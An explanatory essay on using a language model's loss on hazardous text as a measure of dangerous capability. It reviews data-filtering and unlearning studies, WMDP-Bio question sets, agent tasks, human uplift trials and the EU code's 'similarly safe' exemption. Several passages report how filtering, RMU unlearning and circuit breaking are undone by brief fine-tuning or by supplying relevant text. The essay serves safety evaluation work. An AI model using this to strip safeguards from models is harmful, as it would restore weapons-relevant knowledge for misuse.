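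Making and testing dangerous viruses to evaluate a model would create the hazard that the evaluation is meant to prevent. Researchers can use harmless organisms or isolated proteins instead, but then they have to judge how far the results apply to dangerous viruses. A failed experiment would not show that the model is safe either, because, as Trump and colleagues point out, a model could cause concern well before it can help construct a pathogen, for example by improving predictions of what a sequence does or helping to troubleshoot experiments.

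## Loss on hazardous text and the dangerous capabilities of general-purpose models

Chatbots and agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) are trained on text that includes some material on weapons, disease and hacking. An evaluator could measure a model's loss on a collection of such material and treat a low loss as a sign of danger. The best evidence for this approach comes from data-filtering experiments, which compare models trained on text about a subject with similar models trained without it.

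### Filtering medicine out of the training data

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to stop models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a proxy for hazardous knowledge because their models were too small to show any dangerous ability. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

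The simplest filter removed every page that a classifier labelled as medical. This discarded a lot of other text, since only about half the tokens on those pages were medical. It also missed many medical tokens, because 77 percent of all pages contained at least one. Rathi and Radford therefore also filtered individual tokens, in two ways. With masking, the model could read medical tokens as context but did not learn to predict them. Removal also replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never saw it.

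They measured loss on medical papers, biology papers and papers on other subjects. To measure each filter's effect, they estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same medical loss as the filtered one. For the largest model, the unfiltered version would have needed over 7,000 times less compute than the one trained with token removal, and about 30 times less than the one trained with page filtering. Both filters had a larger effect on larger models.

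A factor of 7,000 in compute corresponds to a factor of about 80 in model size, because these models followed Hoffmann and colleagues' rule that parameters and data should grow together, which makes compute grow roughly as the square of model size. The filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered one with 22 million. No model in the main series was that small, so the estimate seems to depend on extending the curve beyond the measurements.

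Rathi and Radford point out that loss may overstate how well token filtering works, because masking acts directly on the loss of medical tokens. They therefore also tested the largest models on multiple-choice questions, including two sets of medical exam questions, and on questions that people commonly ask about their health. The models answered the health questions in their own words, and another model graded the answers.

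| Measure (1.8 billion parameters) | Page filtering | Token filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss | About 30 times less | Over 7,000 times less (removal) |
| Two medical exam benchmarks | Near chance | Near chance |
| Written answers to health questions | Somewhat worse | 10 to 20 times less correct |
| Multiple-choice questions on other subjects | Little change | Little change, with a slight fall in biology |

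The range for written answers is there because the paper gives two different figures. All the measures showed that filtering had reduced medical ability, and both loss and the written answers showed that token filtering had reduced it more. The exam benchmarks showed less about the difference between the filters because scores could hardly fall below chance.

The written answers also show that a model with a high medical loss can learn how to write an answer to a health question without learning the medical facts. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning, a model trained with masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

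Loss was the only usable measure for the smaller models. Even without filtering, these models did so badly on the question sets that Rathi and Radford could not tell whether filtering had made a difference. Loss also let them compare training methods with little compute. They found, for example, that starting the filter 40 percent of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

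A high loss can be falsely reassuring. The researchers applied RMU, an "unlearning" method that scrambles a model's internal values when it reads unwanted text, to models trained on unfiltered data. The models' loss on medical text rose to 10.7 nats per token, three times the loss after token removal. Guessing evenly among the roughly 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give about 11.5 nats, so the models appeared to know almost nothing about medicine.

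But further training on medical text quickly undid the effect. At the largest size, the token-removal model needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model to return to the unfiltered model's loss. The page-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many, even though it had started with a much lower loss than the RMU model. RMU had suppressed knowledge that was still in the parameters, whereas the filtered models had to learn much of it for the first time. The loss before further training did not show this difference.

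### Filtering biological hazards out of a larger model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to remove knowledge related to biological weapons and see whether someone could easily put it back.

Their strict filter removed the 8 to 9 percent of documents that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. A gentler filter passed these documents to a classifier, which kept many of them. Even the version that used the most compute added less than 1 percent to training compute.

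The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 expert-written multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Many of the questions were easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, and three other models each got over half the questions right when shown only the four options. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, which left 868.

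They also used a second format, in which the model saw the question but not the options, and the evaluator compared the length-adjusted log-probabilities of the four answers. This is a measurement of loss, but on short answers that experts had chosen to test a particular fact. The results were:

| Filter in main training | Filter in final stage | Multiple choice (%) | Answer probabilities (%) | General benchmarks (%) |
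|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Strict | Gentle | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Gentle | Gentle | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| Gentle | Strict | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

Filtering lowered scores in both formats. In one, the filtered models scored about 25 percent, as guessing would, so the filtering seemed to have removed all the tested knowledge. In the other, they scored higher, so some knowledge seemed to remain. The best filter also depended on the format. The strict filter followed by the gentle one had the lowest multiple-choice score of the four but the highest score by answer probabilities. These differences are small, and with about 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of roughly 1.5 percentage points.

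In the same paper, O'Brien and colleagues had a model rewrite biology papers to include false information, then trained filtered models on the results. They expected this to make the models more ignorant, but scores on hazardous biology often rose. They suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biological concepts, which helped them guess answers they did not know. Such training could also lower the loss on real papers, because the models would predict the vocabulary better even if the facts they had learned were wrong.

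The filtered models still lacked most of the knowledge that filtering had kept out after 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such a run would cost less than $100 in computing time if the data were available. Obtaining the data may be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

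Several leading developers have said that they filter hazardous material from their training data. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements in 2025 and found that none explained precisely how the developer had judged whether the filter worked. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether developers were using loss to test their filters.

### Ten decisive tokens in a thousand

Filtering changes a model's knowledge of a whole subject, so it affects many tokens at once. A dangerous ability may depend on only a few. Suppose a procedure takes 1,000 tokens to describe, and ten of them are decisive, such as a quantity, a temperature or the name of a component. The other 990 are ordinary prose. If a model gives each decisive token a probability p and each ordinary token a probability q, its loss on the text is:

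L = −(10 ln p + 990 ln q) / 1,000

If errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten decisive tokens right is p¹⁰. Three invented models show how differently the two quantities behave:

| | Decisive tokens (p) | Other tokens (q) | Loss (nats) | Perplexity | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.709 | 2.03 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.687 | 1.99 | 35% |
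| Model C | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.670 | 1.96 | 1 in 10 billion |

Model B's perplexity is only about 2 percent lower than Model A's, but Model B gets the procedure right about a third of the time, while Model A almost never does. Model C has the lowest loss of the three because it predicts ordinary prose slightly better, but it is no more likely than Model A to get the procedure right. An evaluator who ranked the models by loss would therefore wrongly conclude that Model C is the most dangerous.

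Scoring only the decisive tokens would solve this part of the problem, because the loss on them falls from 2.30 nats in Model A to 0.11 in Model B, a difference that is easy to see. But an expert would first have to identify those tokens in every document, and different procedures for the same task may have different decisive steps. An evaluator who does this work is close to writing a set of questions, as in O'Brien's second format.

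The example also assumes that a single mistake ruins the result. Average loss is less misleading when a procedure tolerates mistakes or the user can spot and correct them. If the user corrected half of Model B's errors, each decisive step would succeed 95 percent of the time, and all ten would succeed 60 percent of the time.

### Predicting a text and carrying out a task

Predicting a supplied text is easier than writing one, because the model always has the correct version of the earlier steps. After nine correct steps of a bread recipe, "bake" is an obvious next word. A model that writes its own recipe might leave out the yeast at the second step, and predicting the later steps well will not fix that. An agent also has to respond to results that no document describes, such as an error message from a particular computer.

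The model can also be better at the task than its loss suggests. Suppose a job can be done equally well in two ways, and a model chooses the second 99 percent of the time. If the evaluator's document uses the first, the model's surprisal at the point of choice is 4.6 nats. This raises the loss on the document, even though the model's preferred method would work. The mismatch is worse for agents, because they can complete a task through a long series of actions that resembles no published text.

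Other improvements in loss have little to do with the task. Scientific papers share standard headings, set phrases and ways of citing earlier work, so a model that learns these conventions will better predict papers on all subjects, including dangerous ones. A model may also have memorised a document without being able to adapt its contents to new equipment or a different starting point.

For assistants, refusals and hidden reasoning further weaken the connection between loss on hazardous text and dangerous capabilities. The base model's loss would be easier to interpret, but users interact with the post-trained version, usually with tools.

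### The same model with more information, tools or attempts

A model that has not learned a fact may still be able to use it when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The closed-book version gave the model only the question, while the open-book version added the summary, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book version even though they had not learned the subject.

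A search tool could give a model in use the same kind of help. Connecting one does not change the model's parameters, so its loss on a fixed hazardous text would stay the same. To see any effect, the evaluator would have to put the retrieved material in the prompt, and even then the loss would not show whether the model could find that material itself.

A model that succeeds on an open-book test does not necessarily add much danger because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, a person who can search for the information may not need the model. The added risk depends on how much the model helps someone find, understand and apply the information, and a test that puts the answer in the prompt measures only part of that help.

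The same experiment showed that other safeguards can make up for a weakness of filtering. Circuit breaking, further training that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, stopped models from answering many of the open-book questions. But no combination of filtering and circuit breaking withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the relevant text.

Giving a model more computation when it answers can also raise its score. The EU's code of practice calls for companies to bring out a model's full abilities when they test it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the code's examples of how to do this, including tools, fine-tuning, better prompts and more computation for each answer. It also notes that developers have used flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and reported results for five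 attempts in tests related to chemical and biological weapons.

Allowing several attempts can change a score considerably. If a model succeeds at a task 20 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 67 percent.

The 67 percent figure is more relevant than the 20 percent figure if the user can tell which of the five attempts worked, as with a computer program that either runs or fails. A user who cannot tell may choose a wrong answer, and in a laboratory each failed attempt uses up time and materials.

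The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the EU code's chapter on the most advanced models, lists many such factors as possible sources of risk. They include a model's access to tools and computing power, the amount of human oversight, the number of users, how easily someone could remove the model's safeguards, and the number, ability and motivation of people who might misuse it. Two companies could deploy the same model, with the same loss on every text, and create very different risks.

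### Question sets, agent tasks and trials with people

Evaluators therefore usually test dangerous capabilities more directly. Expert question sets such as WMDP-Bio require the fewest resources of these tests. They concentrate on facts that specialists consider important, so a change in knowledge of those facts is not averaged out over thousands of ordinary words. In O'Brien's experiment, filtering lowered the multiple-choice score by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the filter.

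Question sets still measure knowledge rather than the ability to use it. O'Brien and colleagues say that WMDP-Bio does not directly test dangerous biological ability, which may also require interpreting images and using tools. Leaked questions and guessable options can make a model look more capable than it is, while an unfamiliar format can make it look less capable. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, brief training on multiple-choice questions raised accuracy on new questions of the same kind from 23 to 66 percent. Most of this gain probably came from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

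Agent tasks test whether a model can use its knowledge to get results. In a typical cybersecurity test, the evaluator gives the model a computer, tools and a goal, such as reading a protected file on a practice server. A program then checks whether the model reached the goal. The model does not have to produce any particular text, and it can recover from mistakes.

A failure in such a test is harder to interpret than a success. The model may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have given it poor tools, a confusing prompt or too little time. But the practice server may be easier to attack than a real one, where defenders would notice and respond. An evaluator can learn more by recording intermediate steps, such as whether the model found the weakness but failed to exploit it.

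Human uplift trials measure how much a model adds to what people can already do. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, then compare how well the two groups complete a task. Unlike measurements of the model alone, this comparison reflects users' skill and persistence and accounts for information they could have found on the internet.

These trials are slow and need many participants. Suppose 20 of 100 people succeed without the model and 30 of 100 with it. The estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, but its standard error is about 6 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2 to 22 points. This result is consistent with either no benefit or a large one. Researchers also cannot ask people to make a real weapon, so they use a harmless substitute or ask for a written plan.

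O'Brien and colleagues quote several conclusions from developers in 2025 that reflect this uncertainty. Anthropic said it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind warned that within a few months, later versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might be able to give novices a critical level of help. All three statements concern what a person could achieve with the model, or a level of ability defined that way, and no loss value corresponds to them.

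The European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes combining signs of increased capability with benchmarks designed specifically for safety, which it notes are still at an early stage. Loss could be one of these signs of capability, which would be used to decide when a closer examination is necessary.

### Loss as an early warning

The strongest practical argument for measuring loss on hazardous text is that it takes little compute. Scoring one token takes about two operations per parameter. For a model of the size that O'Brien and colleagues trained, scoring 10 million tokens would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, compared with 3.1 × 10²² for training. A developer could repeat the measurement at 100 points during training and add less than 0.05 percent to the total compute. Agent tasks and trials with people would be far too expensive to repeat that often.

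Because loss is also informative for models too weak to be tested with question sets, a developer could use small models to choose a filter before paying for a large training run. But filters may not keep getting more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford suggest that much larger models might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples a filter misses, or from material that a search tool supplies.

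An evaluator would need a comparison to interpret changes in loss. Almost any improvement in a model lowers its loss on hazardous text a little. Rathi and Radford's use of biology papers alongside medical ones suggests a solution, which is to track a harmless subject that resembles the hazardous one. These invented results show the difference:

| Change between two versions of a model | Hazardous text (nats) | Similar harmless text (nats) | Likely explanation |
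|---|---|---|---|
| First case | −0.10 | −0.10 | General improvement |
| Second case | −0.10 | −0.02 | New hazardous material in the training data |
| Third case | −0.02 | −0.02 | Little change in either |

The first case would deserve attention, because a generally better model may also be more dangerous. The second would be a good reason to inspect the training data and run more direct tests sooner. The third would not justify cancelling tests, since an improvement on ten decisive tokens could produce a change of that size.

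This use of loss resembles how Anthropic previously used effective compute, to decide when to run tests but not to predict their results. An external evaluator could use loss this way only with permission to score its own text on the developer's model, preferably the base model. It would also have to keep the hazardous text out of the developer's training data.

### The EU's test for a similarly safe model

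The EU code's exemption from independent external evaluation depends on whether a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. It could cover several models at once. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains small, medium and large models together. If the company can show that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the others, it may not have to repeat the whole process for each.

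The earlier model must itself qualify as a safe reference. It must have been on the market before the EU published the chapter, or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must also know enough about it and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. Appendix 2.2 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* then sets three conditions for the new model, which apply separately to each type of risk:

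- The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on every relevant "light-weight" benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

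The appendix does not mention loss. The second condition relies on benchmark scores, which have the weaknesses that O'Brien and colleagues found in WMDP-Bio. These scores can also hide differences between models that both perform close to chance, as the medical exams did for Rathi and Radford's two kinds of filter.

Random variation can also make a new model fail the condition when it is no more capable than the old one. Suppose two equally capable models take ten independent benchmarks, and each is as likely as the other to score higher on any of them. Without a margin of error, the new model would meet the condition on all ten only about once in 1,000 times. The code therefore needs some tolerance, but a wide margin could let a real increase in capability pass. The code calls for a safety margin to cover measurement error and missing information but doesn't give a number.

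Loss could provide additional evidence to help with both problems. It varies less than a score on a few hundred questions, and it can differ between models that both score at chance. A clear fall in loss on hazardous text, with no similar fall on related harmless text, might count as a known difference in capability under the third condition. An unchanged loss would be much weaker evidence that the condition was met, particularly if the new model had better tools or was allowed to reason for longer.
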